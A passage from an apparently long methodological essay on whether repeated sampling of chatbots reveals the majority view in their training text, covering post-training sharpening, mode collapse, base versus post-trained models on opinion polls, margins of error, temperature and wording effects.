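Sharpening reliably preserves the majority position only if both sides spread their answers over wordings in a similar way. The table doesn't show this because it treats each position as a single answer. In the earlier example, 40% of answers called a tax "unfair", and the 60% that supported it were split evenly among "fair", "overdue" and "sensible". Cubing these shares gives "unfair" a weight of 0.064 and the three supporting words 0.008 each, or 0.024 together. After sharpening, 73% of the answers oppose the tax. Grouping answers by position before counting them doesn't help here, because training has already changed the proportions.

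### Why raters favour familiar text

Reward training would sharpen a model if people gave higher ratings to text that the base model already found likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do, and call the tendency typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research in which people like what they have met before and find easily processed statements more believable. Their model of a rating is

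reward = true usefulness + α × log(base probability) + noise

where α measures how much raters favour typical text when usefulness is equal. Putting this reward into the formula above turns exp(α log p / β) into p raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the base probability p gives an exponent of

γ = 1 + α/β

So any positive α sharpens the distribution. The exponent of 3 in the example means that α is twice β. When several answers are equally useful, typicality favours the one that is most likely under the base model.

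To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how likely two large base models were to produce each response. The more likely response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

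The test makes some bias of this kind believable, but whether familiarity itself causes the bias is less clear, since a clearly written response may be both more likely and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct. The estimates also can't go directly into the formula for γ, because they come from a rating scale and from likelihoods per token, while the formula uses the reward in a particular training run and the probability of the whole answer.

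If typicality bias were the only thing post-training added, a chatbot's answers would be a fairly good guide to the base model's most likely answer. But on questions about abortion or immigration, "true usefulness" includes everything else that developers and raters want, such as tact, balance and avoiding offence. Rewarding these qualities can favour either side of the debate.

### When every draw is the same

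With enough sharpening, a model gives nearly the same answer on every draw, which researchers call mode collapse. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for the name of a US state, they got California and Texas over and over.

Theorists disagree about how well the drift penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* derives from the formula that every answer with some probability in the old model keeps some in the new one, and concludes that collapse cannot happen. That is correct if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but an answer can keep some probability and still be too rare to sample. An advantage of 10β multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and an answer with a probability of one in 30,000 will almost certainly not appear in a hundred draws. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure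 to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the distribution that training aims for is itself concentrated, so a model could collapse even if the training worked perfectly.

The loss of variety depends on the training data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of post-training. Its Think and Instruct versions went through the same sequence of methods with different data. Across 13 models and 15 tasks, the same method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. The loss persisted whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first, so it lies in the model's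 weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Part of the effect may come from the chat format. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating a user's turn from the assistant's narrow the range of outputs, and that raising the temperature doesn't restore it. A researcher using an open model can leave those markers out, but doing so probably won't undo a change in the weights.

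Mode collapse removes the information that repeated sampling is supposed to collect. If a chatbot opposes a tax in all 100 draws, its base model might have opposed it 95% or 55% of the time, or even 30% if the reward favoured opposition. More draws from the same chatbot won't distinguish these cases.

### Early evidence from opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, were among the first to compare models before and after post-training using a large set of polls. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, rather than sampling answers, and scored how similar these probabilities were to the survey responses on a scale from 0 to 1.

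None of the models matched the public well, and OpenAI's post-trained models did worse than its base models. The base model davinci was most similar to moderates, with a similarity score of 0.79. The post-trained text-davinci-003 was most similar to liberals, at 0.72, and scored only 0.71 with moderates. On most questions it gave a single option a probability above 0.99. Its approval of Joe Biden was over 99%, though surely less than 99% of the text about him on the web is approving.

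Santurkar and colleagues then sharpened the survey responses of various political groups and compared them with the model's answers. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. Its answers therefore seem to have both moved towards particular groups and lost the disagreement within those groups. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups resembled the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, but they couldn't establish that the raters were the cause.

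The base models' better scores need careful interpretation, because the small base model ada scored higher than the much larger davinci with every ideological and income group. This is probably because the score favours models that spread their probability widely, as real survey responses are spread out too, and not because the weaker model had learned more about American opinion. A model that guesses at random can therefore look more representative than one with definite answers.

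In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families came out near the centre, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the corpus is politically balanced and that post-training adds the lean.

The base models' results were mostly indistinguishable from random answers. About 42% of their responses were invalid, against 11% for the chat models. Rozado also checked the software that sorted responses into the permitted answers, and its sorting matched his own reading 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% for base models. He called the base-model results inconclusive and suggested that a lean in the training text might become visible only after post-training has taught a model to answer questions coherently. A score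 near the centre can also come from strong views on both sides that cancel out.

His other experiment gives clearer evidence that later training can set a model's politics. He trained GPT-3.5 further on about 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning articles, book excerpts and synthetic answers, and it then scored as right-leaning on the tests. A similar amount of left-leaning material moved another copy to the left. Both sets were tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, but each outweighed whatever political balance the original corpus had.

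### Sampling opinions and estimating them

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of step 3 on both kinds of model. It separates two tasks that earlier work often confused. In emulation, a model answers many times as if it were a survey participant, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model gives its estimate of the percentages directly, and these form its stated distribution.

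Grief-Albert and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of three models, Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B, on 59 four-option questions about economic subjects from a September 2019 Pew survey. They ran every question under seven conditions. One gave no description of the participant, and the others described the participant as a Democrat, a Republican, very liberal, very conservative, upper-income or Protestant.

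For emulation, the researchers collected 100 free-text answers to each question and had another model assign each one to an option. The base models received an interview transcript that stopped where the participant would speak. The researchers told the post-trained models to simulate a participant and, when there was no description, to reflect the full range of American opinion. They sampled these models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

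They measured error mainly by the Wasserstein distance. It is the average number of steps answers would have to move along a four-option scale to match the human distribution, so 0 is a perfect match and 3 is the worst possible. The table gives averages over the seven conditions.

| Model pair | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Stated distribution, base | Stated distribution, post-trained |
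|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

A flat distribution, with 25% on every option, has an error of 0.582, so sampling the post-trained models was about as good as assuming that people choose at random, or worse. The base models did better than their post-trained versions in every condition.

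The main reason was mode collapse. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how many pairs of neighbouring words two answers to the same question shared. By this measure, the post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, even at the high temperature.

Base models also preserved the differences between groups better. In base models, the pattern of which groups disagreed most with each other correlated with the human pattern at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 in post-trained models. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them, as if each answer came from a stereotype of the group.

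The result reversed when the models had to write percentages. The post-trained Qwen and the larger post-trained Olmo were more accurate than their base versions, and the two versions of the smaller Olmo were nearly tied. Claude Opus 4.6, for which no base version was available, had the lowest error, at 0.267.

The larger post-trained Olmo had an error of 0.643 when sampled and 0.347 when asked for percentages. It had evidently learned a good deal about how Americans divide on these questions, but repeated sampling didn't show this. A chatbot that always gives the same answer may therefore have learned from a corpus full of disagreement. Its stated percentages don't measure the corpus either, since it may have learned them from reports of polls.

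Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training gives the model one character, the helpful assistant. When asked to speak as a Republican, the model gives an assistant's impression of a Republican, and a hundred such impressions are much alike. When asked for percentages, it answers as a helpful assistant would answer any factual question. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just reduces randomness. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

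The base models' success supports the inference less than the table suggests. Grief-Albert and colleagues also report the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option, no matter how far they move. It averaged 0.25 to 0.27 for sampled base models, against 0.27 for the flat distribution, and the base models beat the flat distribution in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Their answers tended to be close to the right option but not on it. An error of this size could erase a 60% majority, since moving a tenth of the answers is enough to produce a tie.

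Some of the error may come from the procedure. The model used to sort the answers matched a human annotator 74% of the time and failed to classify 13% to 21% of each base model's answers. The survey used for comparison is also several years older than much of the training text, and it measured the public's views rather than the content of the corpus.

### Whether the favourite answer changes

Someone who wants only the majority view mainly needs to know whether post-training just sharpens the base model's distribution or also changes its most likely answer. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from psychology experiments in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts from about 208,000 participants, with almost 26 million responses, and measured how well models predicted each response.

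Post-trained models predicted worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. Sharpening alone can't explain this, because it would have left the most likely answer unchanged, and the post-trained models would have picked the human response at least as often as before. The most likely answer must therefore sometimes have changed. The differences were small on average, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. But the gap has grown. Among Qwen's instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

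Post-training can make a model better or worse at predicting what people do, depending on the task. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on about 10,000 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, and it kept a clear lead when both models received the same prompt format. In games with only one round, and in choices between lotteries, the post-trained models usually predicted better. Shapira and colleagues argue that this is because post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. Many people do roughly that in a simple game, but after several rounds they retaliate and bear grudges.

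On a political question, a similar shift would favour the answer that raters consider respectable. The model's answers would then match the majority view in the corpus only where most writers hold the respectable view. The games don't test this directly, but *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing "aligned" (post-trained) models with base models.

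Researchers tested six pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They gave the models short descriptions of a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about some group, such as a religion or a political party, and asked for that person's opinion. A third of the descriptions specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the post-trained models' answers. When the subject changed to cargo shorts, the difference disappeared. Post-training had evidently suppressed hostility to groups of people far more than hostility to clothes, as developers intend. As a result, post-trained models' answers misrepresent the training text most on the sensitive subjects where people most want to infer what it says.

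In a second study, Lyman and colleagues had the models imitate 1,322 real survey participants who had each described Democrats and Republicans in four words. The human participants used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats, and so did the base models. This difference was much smaller in the post-trained models, which were also too positive overall. But the post-trained models came closer than the base models to the human participants in how rarely they mentioned social groups, and they were better at producing four words and then stopping. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better and that researchers should test both on their own task.

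Reasoning models probably make the problem worse, although the evidence on opinions is thin. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on problems with checkable answers often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, as would be expected if its attempts had become more alike. The training seems to matter more than writing out steps. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that asking a model to reason step by step made no significant difference to the accuracy or variety of its simulated survey answers.

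Current chatbots also disagree with one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six recent models, among them GPT-6 Sol, played the members of a real citizens' panel that had considered whether to resume construction of a plant. Before the simulated members received any information, between 29% and 89% of them supported resuming, depending on the model. Five of the six models differed significantly from the real panel. Developers draw on much of the same web, so it is hard to believe that their corpora differ by 60 points on this question. The models were better at ranking groups, and usually identified the more supportive of two groups when those groups differed by more than five points in the real panel.

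### The base models that nobody can sample

The evidence favours a base model for anyone who wants to learn about a corpus by counting answers, but developers don't release the base versions of the strongest models. Grief-Albert and colleagues say they therefore can't tell whether their results hold for those models. Even developers of open models have become less willing to release large base models. The model that best predicted human behaviour in one set of tests was Qwen2.5-72B, which is from an older generation. Binz and colleagues, who ran the tests, note that the latest Qwen generations have no base models that large.

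The base models still available are awkward to use. In the four-word task, most of the base models that Lyman and colleagues tested kept writing after the fourth word. One repeated sentences about the person's background until it reached the length limit, and another usually stopped after a single word. The interview transcript that Grief-Albert and colleagues used works better because a base model only has to continue it, though it limits the context to what people say in interviews.

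The label "base" is not entirely reliable either. Santurkar and colleagues warned that some of the models they classed as base might have had instruction training that the companies hadn't described. Even a true base model may copy some chatbot output, because many developers now add synthetic text to the pretraining corpus.

A researcher can sample an open base model to learn something about its corpus, and can check the result with Olmo 3, whose developers also published the training data. This doesn't reveal the majority view in the corpus behind GPT-6 or Claude. But if the base and post-trained versions of several open models give opposite majority answers to a question, a closed chatbot's answer to it is poor evidence about the chatbot's corpus. Agreement between the versions supports the opposite conclusion less strongly, because the closed model went through different post-training.

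## Drawing the answers, and what averaging leaves in place

By the law of large numbers, drawing more independent answers from the same model, with the same prompt and sampling settings, brings the observed shares closer only to the model's own probabilities under those conditions.

For one-word answers, the software computes the probability of each answer before drawing one. A researcher who can read these probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues did with answer letters, gets from a single calculation the same result as infinitely many draws. Researchers can use repeated draws instead when the developer hides the probabilities or the answers are too varied to list, but they can't learn more about the training text from the draws than from the probabilities themselves.

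### How many draws are enough

If the model's true share is p and the draws are independent, the standard error of the observed share after n draws is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. For a true share of 70%, the margin is about ±28 points with 10 draws, which is how many Judge Newsom took from each chatbot. It is ±16 with 30 draws, ±9 with 100 and ±2 with 2,160, the number of answers that one opinion study collected for each statement. Halving the margin takes four times as many draws.

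The number of draws needed to identify the majority answer depends mostly on how close the split is. If the model's split is 60/40, 60% is 10 points from a tie, and the margin of error shrinks to that size after about 92 draws. At 52/48, the gap is 2 points, and shrinking the margin of error to match takes about 2,400 draws.

The formula fails when every draw gives the same answer, because it gives a margin of zero. A model that gives a different answer 3% of the time still has a 5% chance of giving its usual answer in all 100 draws. A hundred matching answers therefore show only that the model's chance of giving a different one is probably below 3%. Matching answers like these are common after mode collapse.

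### Draws that share a prompt

Researchers often vary the wording of a question and take several draws for each version, because they want the model's answer to the question in general. In that case the draws are no longer independent, since answers to the same wording tend to resemble one another. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. With m draws per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative is

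total draws / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 72 prompts get 30 draws each, and draws from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 2,160 draws are worth about 223 independent ones, and the margin of error for a 70% share is ±6 points instead of ±2. A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. With an average share of 70%, it means the shares for individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 25 points.

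| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Total draws | Equivalent independent draws | Margin at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 10 | 720 | 195 | ±6.4 |
| 72 | 30 | 2,160 | 223 | ±6.0 |
| 72 | 1,000 | 72,000 | 239 | ±5.8 |
| 216 | 10 | 2,160 | 584 | ±3.7 |
| 2,160 | 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 | ±1.9 |

With 72 prompts, no number of draws can give more information than 72/0.3 = 240 independent ones. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on more prompts than on more repeats. Even this limit assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the ways to ask the question, but one research team usually writes all of them.

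### A precise wrong number

The margin of error measures how far the observed share may be from the model's own share. It doesn't include the gap between the model's share and whatever the researcher wants to know. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, write the expected error of n separate requests as the sum of a fixed mismatch and noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

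Suppose 50% of the relevant text supports a tax but the model supports it in 60% of its answers. The typical error, combining the 10-point bias with the noise, is about 13 points with 30 draws, 11 with 100 and 10 with 2,160, so going beyond a hundred draws barely reduces it. Extra draws can also mislead the researcher, because the margin of error keeps shrinking around the wrong number. With 30 draws, the margin is about ±18 points and the interval will usually include the true 50%. With 2,160, the margin is ±2 and the researcher will wrongly report that a clear majority of the text supports the tax.

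Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate this with a case in which 40% of people would say yes and the model says yes 60% of the time. The interval is too wide to be useful with up to about six draws, and too narrow to contain the true 40% from about 18 draws on. They conclude that researchers who simulate surveys should limit the number of draws so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the model's bias.

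### What temperature does to the shares

For answers of a single token, temperature has an exact effect. If the model's probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, then at temperature T the software draws answer i with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at a temperature of T = 1 doesn't change the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures widen a 60/40 split to 69/31 at T = 0.5, 88/12 at T = 0.2 and 100/0 at T = 0. Temperatures above 1 narrow it, to 55/45 at T = 2. Two researchers who question the same model at different temperatures can therefore report very different levels of agreement among its answers.

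Lowering the temperature doesn't change how one-word answers rank by frequency, so it helps someone who only wants to know which answer is most common. At T = 0.2, a 52/48 split becomes 60/40, which takes about 92 draws to tell from a tie instead of 2,400. At T = 0, one draw is enough.

Longer answers work differently because the software applies the formula at each token, not to the answer as a whole. Suppose a model starts its answer about a tax with "It" 60% of the time and "I" 40% of the time. After "It", it calls the tax fair 55% of the time and unfair 45% of the time. After "I", it opposes the tax 90% of the time and supports it 10% of the time. Overall, 63% of its answers oppose the tax (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.9).

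| Temperature | One-word answer, split 60/40: share of the majority | Longer answer: share against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 35% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the model always starts with "It" and calls the tax fair, although most of its answers at temperature 1 oppose the tax. The model's most likely complete answer is the opposing one that starts with "I", which has a probability of 36%, against 33% for "It is fair". The software never produces that answer at temperature zero because it commits to the likelier first word, "It".

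Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, note that the passage a reasoning model writes before answering may already determine its answer. In that case, the probabilities at the final word reflect that one chain of reasoning, not the model's initial choice among positions.

Other settings can remove minority answers altogether. A common one, called top-p, restricts the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a limit such as 0.95. If a model gives one word a probability of 96% and another 4%, the second word can never appear at that limit, even at temperature 1. In their main tests, Gu and colleagues used the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models, which combine a top-p of 0.95 with a temperature of 0.6.

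### Why each draw needs a fresh session

The standard error formula assumes that one answer has no effect on the next. In a continuous chat, the earlier answers become part of the prompt, so each draw comes from a different distribution.

Gu and colleagues measured the effect by repeatedly asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a random digit from 0 to 9. When the prompt listed all its previous digits, the overall shares were fairly even, but the model tended to move away from its recent choices. When the prompt showed only the last digit, the answers swung back and forth, with a correlation that changed sign at every step. On a political question, a model that avoids repeating itself would make opinion look more evenly divided than answers drawn separately would, and a model that tends to stay consistent would make it look less so.

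Asking for many answers in a single response has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues compared 1,000 numbers in one response with 1,000 separate requests, and most models came closer to the requested distribution in the single response. They attribute this to the model's ability to balance later numbers against earlier ones. That may be useful for producing varied test data, but as a sample of the model's answer distribution, a list of 1,000 answers is closer to one draw than to 1,000.

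Fresh sessions don't guarantee independence either. For two models, Zhao and colleagues found that the distance from the target rose gradually as the number of separate requests grew. Independent draws from an unchanging distribution don't tend to do this, so either the rise was chance or something changed while they were collecting answers. Draws spread over several weeks may come from different versions of a chatbot, as they did in Waldo and Boussard's test.

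### A hundred rounds of the Political Compass

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) is an early example of the method. The researchers gave ChatGPT the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire about economic and social views, to rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), with no neutral option. They collected its answers without an assigned role and in the roles of an average Democrat, an average Republican, a radical Democrat and a radical Republican.

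Answers to the same statement in the same role often ranged all the way from 0 to 3, so the researchers ran the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time. They then used the bootstrap. For each statement, they picked 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, allowing repeats, took the mean, and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of these means estimates the sampling error without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

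The bootstrap adds no new answers, and for a simple mean it gives nearly the same result as a formula. The statement with the most variable default answers had a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.905. Its standard error is 0.905/√100, or about 0.09, which gives a margin of about ±0.18 on the four-point scale, so a hundred rounds were enough to estimate the averages precisely.

Across the 62 statements, the default averages had a correlation of 0.96 with the averages for the Democrat and −0.12 with those for the Republican, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The default answers also had correlations of 0.98 with those for a British Labour supporter and 0.97 with those for a supporter of Lula, Brazil's left-wing president. On 62 politically neutral questions, the answers for both American roles agreed strongly with the default answers, as expected if the main result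 was about politics.

Motoki and colleagues, whose study made repeated sampling popular for political questions, concluded that ChatGPT had a strong and systematic left-wing bias. They did not conclude that most of its training text leans left, though people now often infer this from the study. They named the training data and the algorithm as possible sources of the bias, and wrote that they could not tell which was responsible, though both probably contributed. They counted as training data both text collected from the web and text that developers had chosen to add.

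Critics doubted even the narrower conclusion. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT directly. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 (84%) and GPT-3.5 on 33 (53%). When the prompt required a multiple-choice answer, both models gave one about 80% of the time. The original study had no refusals, which the critics attributed to an even stricter prompt and an older model, text-davinci-003, that ChatGPT did not use. An average over forced answers shows what a model picks when it has to pick something, and GPT-4 would otherwise have given no opinion on most of these statements.

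They also object that Motoki and colleagues put dozens of statements into the same prompt, so the answers within a round could influence one another. Their other objection to the sampling is that the prompt asked for the model's own choice, then the average Democrat's, then the average Republican's. AI Snake Oil reports Colin Fraser's finding that when the Republican came before the Democrat, the model's "own" answers mostly agreed with the Republican.

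If Fraser is right, the case shows a limit of averaging. Shuffling the statements over 100 rounds evened out the effect of their order. But the order of the parties was the same in every round, so averaging did not reduce its effect, and neither more rounds nor the bootstrap could have revealed it.

### Asking a model for a known distribution

Nobody knows what share of a model's answers should go to each position on a political question, so several groups have instead asked models to sample from a distribution with known shares, such as a fair die. Inferring what most training text says from a model's repeated answers doesn't strictly require the model to be good at this, because the inference uses the shares it produces without being told any. But prompting a model for the opinion of a randomly chosen American relies on its ability to turn what it has learned about a population into answers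 in the right proportions.

In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023), Renda, Hopkins and Carbin tested four sizes of the base model LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of the smallest one trained to follow instructions. They asked for evenly spread numbers between 0 and 1, and for sentences from a small artificial grammar with stated probabilities, such as a 40% chance that a noun is "cat". For separate draws, they avoided sampling error by reading the probability of each possible answer directly.

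Only the two largest models, given at least one example number in the prompt, came close to the even spread. Their error was less than a tenth that of a randomly chosen distribution. Every model did poorly on the grammar. Alpaca produced valid answers more often than the LLaMA model of the same size, but in worse proportions.

Renda and colleagues found separate draws more accurate than lists. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite three years later, possibly because they tested different models. Renda and colleagues mainly used small base models, which tended to get stuck in a pattern when writing a list. Zhao and colleagues used much newer, mostly post-trained models, which could write a balanced list but repeated the same few answers when asked for one at a time. Renda and colleagues also caution that separate draws may not always be better.

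Zhao and colleagues ran the larger test, with 11 models and 15 distributions at temperature 1. When the draws were made in separate requests, ten of the models failed a statistical test on every distribution. Llama 4 Scout passed only on the simplest one, a weighted coin that should come up 1 in 70% of draws. Eight models missed that share by 27 to 32 points, about the same error as a model that always answers 1. This weakness in sampling may explain why the larger post-trained Olmo stated poll percentages much more accurately than its sampled answers reproduced them.

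To find where in training the problem arises, Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit, with reasoning turned off, and examined the probabilities of the first token. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%. The post-trained version gave one digit 66% and another 31%. In Olmo 3, no digit was above 14% before post-training, but one had 69% afterward. This agrees with the evidence from opinion questions that base models keep more of their variety.

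They also tried temperatures from 0 to 10. At high temperatures the shares moved closer to even but never passed a statistical test for evenness, and at the highest the models often failed to give a usable answer. The preferences are hard to trace to the corpus. Gu and colleagues suspect that models favour 7 and 42 because those numbers are common in the training text. But when they asked for a random choice from five words such as "left" and "fire", the favourite changed with the order of the list, which word frequency can't explain.

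Strong models could convert random numbers supplied in the prompt into draws from a requested distribution. This works for someone who needs a fair die, but it doesn't help a researcher infer what most of the training text says, because the researcher would have to tell the model the shares that the draws are supposed to reveal.

### How many people a set of answers is worth

Huang and colleagues express a model's bias as a number of survey respondents, κ. They compare the model to a call centre with a hidden staff of κ people, picked at random from the population, one of whom answers each query. A caller who rings thousands of times learns exactly what those κ people think, but still knows no more about the whole population than a survey of κ people would show.

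To estimate κ, they use questions with known human answers. They build intervals from the first k simulated answers to each question and find the largest k at which the intervals still contain the human average on nearly all questions. A more biased model fails at a smaller k. They then divide that k by 2 because they had widened the intervals so that a biased model could succeed.

They tested eight models on 385 questions from the Pew surveys and 412 school mathematics questions, and gave the models profiles of people to imitate. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, with a κ of about 58 people. On the mathematics questions, where the models had to get as many answers wrong as real pupils do, every model had a κ of about 20 people or fewer.

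A survey of 58 people has a margin of about ±13 points on a yes-or-no question, and no number of answers from GPT-4o would give a smaller one. The figure of 58 somewhat understates how well the model does on most questions, because the intervals have to work on about 95% of them, so κ depends mostly on the questions where the model does worst. The models are also old, and newer ones may score higher.

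*Synthetic social data* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. It made 90 comparisons, each between one model and the survey on one question, and the answers differed by a statistically significant amount in 94.4% of them. Significance alone means little, because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough draws. More usefully, the paper found that very small human samples, even skewed ones, were a better guide to the full survey than the models were.

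Repeated draws can still help to correct a bias when combined with outside data. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, trained a separate program to predict human answers from a model's answers. On three datasets, it cut the error in predicting a population's average answer by up to 58%. Giving the program all the draws for a question usually worked better than giving it one draw or their mean, because the spread of the answers also contains information. But the program needed human answers to learn the correction. Correcting a model's answers towards its corpus would require counts of the positions in that corpus on at least some similar questions.

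### Whether pooling models helps

Judge Newsom used three chatbots, but the errors of different models cancel out only if they point in different directions. If each of m models has an error of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, then averaging them is as good as averaging m / (1 + (m − 1)r) models with unrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, six models are as good as 1.7 unrelated ones, and even a thousand are only as good as about 2. This is the same arithmetic as for draws that share a prompt, with models in place of prompts.

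Zhao and colleagues provide data on both kinds of error, although they didn't pool the models themselves. They asked six models for 1,000 descriptions each of a person in a coat, and specified how often each trait should appear. The target for men was 49.5%, but the models produced between 2.8% and 75.0%, with two too high and four too low. Averaging the six results gives 36.8%, which is 13 points off, roughly half the 25-point error of a typical single model.

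Pooling the models' answers would not have reduced the average error for height. The target average was 169 centimetres, and all six models' averages were too high, at 171.3 to 173.0. The pooled average is off by 3.3 centimetres, the same as the models' average error. The models also all produced too many green coats. Green should have made up one coat in seven, but it made up between 28% and 96%.

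Political answers probably contain both errors that vary between models and errors that models share. The six models that played members of a citizens' panel disagreed by up to 60 points, so averaging their answers would at least avoid the extremes. But Rozado found that most of 24 chat models leaned the same way, and "carrot" was the favourite vegetable across 105 models. Developers train on overlapping web text, use similar post-training methods, and sometimes train on one another's output. Where these practices produce the same error in every model, pooling the answers makes the error look like a consensus.

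Each model has its own training corpus, so an average over GPT, Claude and Gemini estimates, at best, something like the average position of several overlapping corpora, with weights that nobody chose. It doesn't estimate the majority position in any one corpus. For a claim about one model's training text, the other models are more useful as a check than as part of the average, since the text they share can't explain a disagreement.

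## Varying the wording and the form of the answer

Averaging many answers can't remove the effect of anything that stays the same in every prompt, such as the order of the parties in Motoki and colleagues' test. To find such an effect, the researcher has to change the prompt.

A model's answers to a fixed prompt can look stable. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered moral questions about healthcare, ten times for each version of a case. A typical configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of the repeats, depending on the question.

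Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the effects of repeating and rewording separately. They put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models, using 30 versions of the instructions that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6's settings made it give the same answer on every repeat, so repetition alone would have suggested that it was completely certain. But when it was asked to rate how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, its answer changed under 25 of the 29 other versions. The standard deviation was 1.23 points, so the answers may have stayed on the same side of the scale.

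People's survey answers also depend on wording, but researchers can't simply apply pollsters' corrections to models. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions, with 50 draws per question. No model consistently followed the known human patterns. Typing errors, which barely affect people's answers, changed the models' answers significantly.

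### A procedure for testing the wording

A researcher can look for wording effects in seven steps.

1. Paraphrase the question several times, ideally with more than one person writing the versions.
2. Negate it, for example by asking both whether the model supports a tax and whether it opposes it. Purushothama and colleagues found that adding a negation to a question about the meaning of a legal term shifted the judgments of a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model by 44 points, and those of its post-trained version by 46.
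3. Reverse the order of the options in half the draws. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) adopted this remedy after finding that order moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Change the labels, for example from A and B to 1 and 2, independently of the order.
5. Allow free text, and group the answers by position afterwards.
6. Record refusals and neutral answers in categories of their own.
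7. Compare the spread between prompts with the spread within them.

*QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates several of these steps, including reversing the options and changing their labels.

The last step needs a small calculation. Even if wording had no effect, the shares for different prompts would vary by chance, with a variance of about p(1 − p)/n for a share of p and n answers per prompt. Wording accounts for the rest:

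wording variance = variance between prompts − average of p(1 − p)/n

The researcher should choose the wordings before seeing any answers. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone keeps changing a prompt until the model gives the answer they want.

### One question in four wordings

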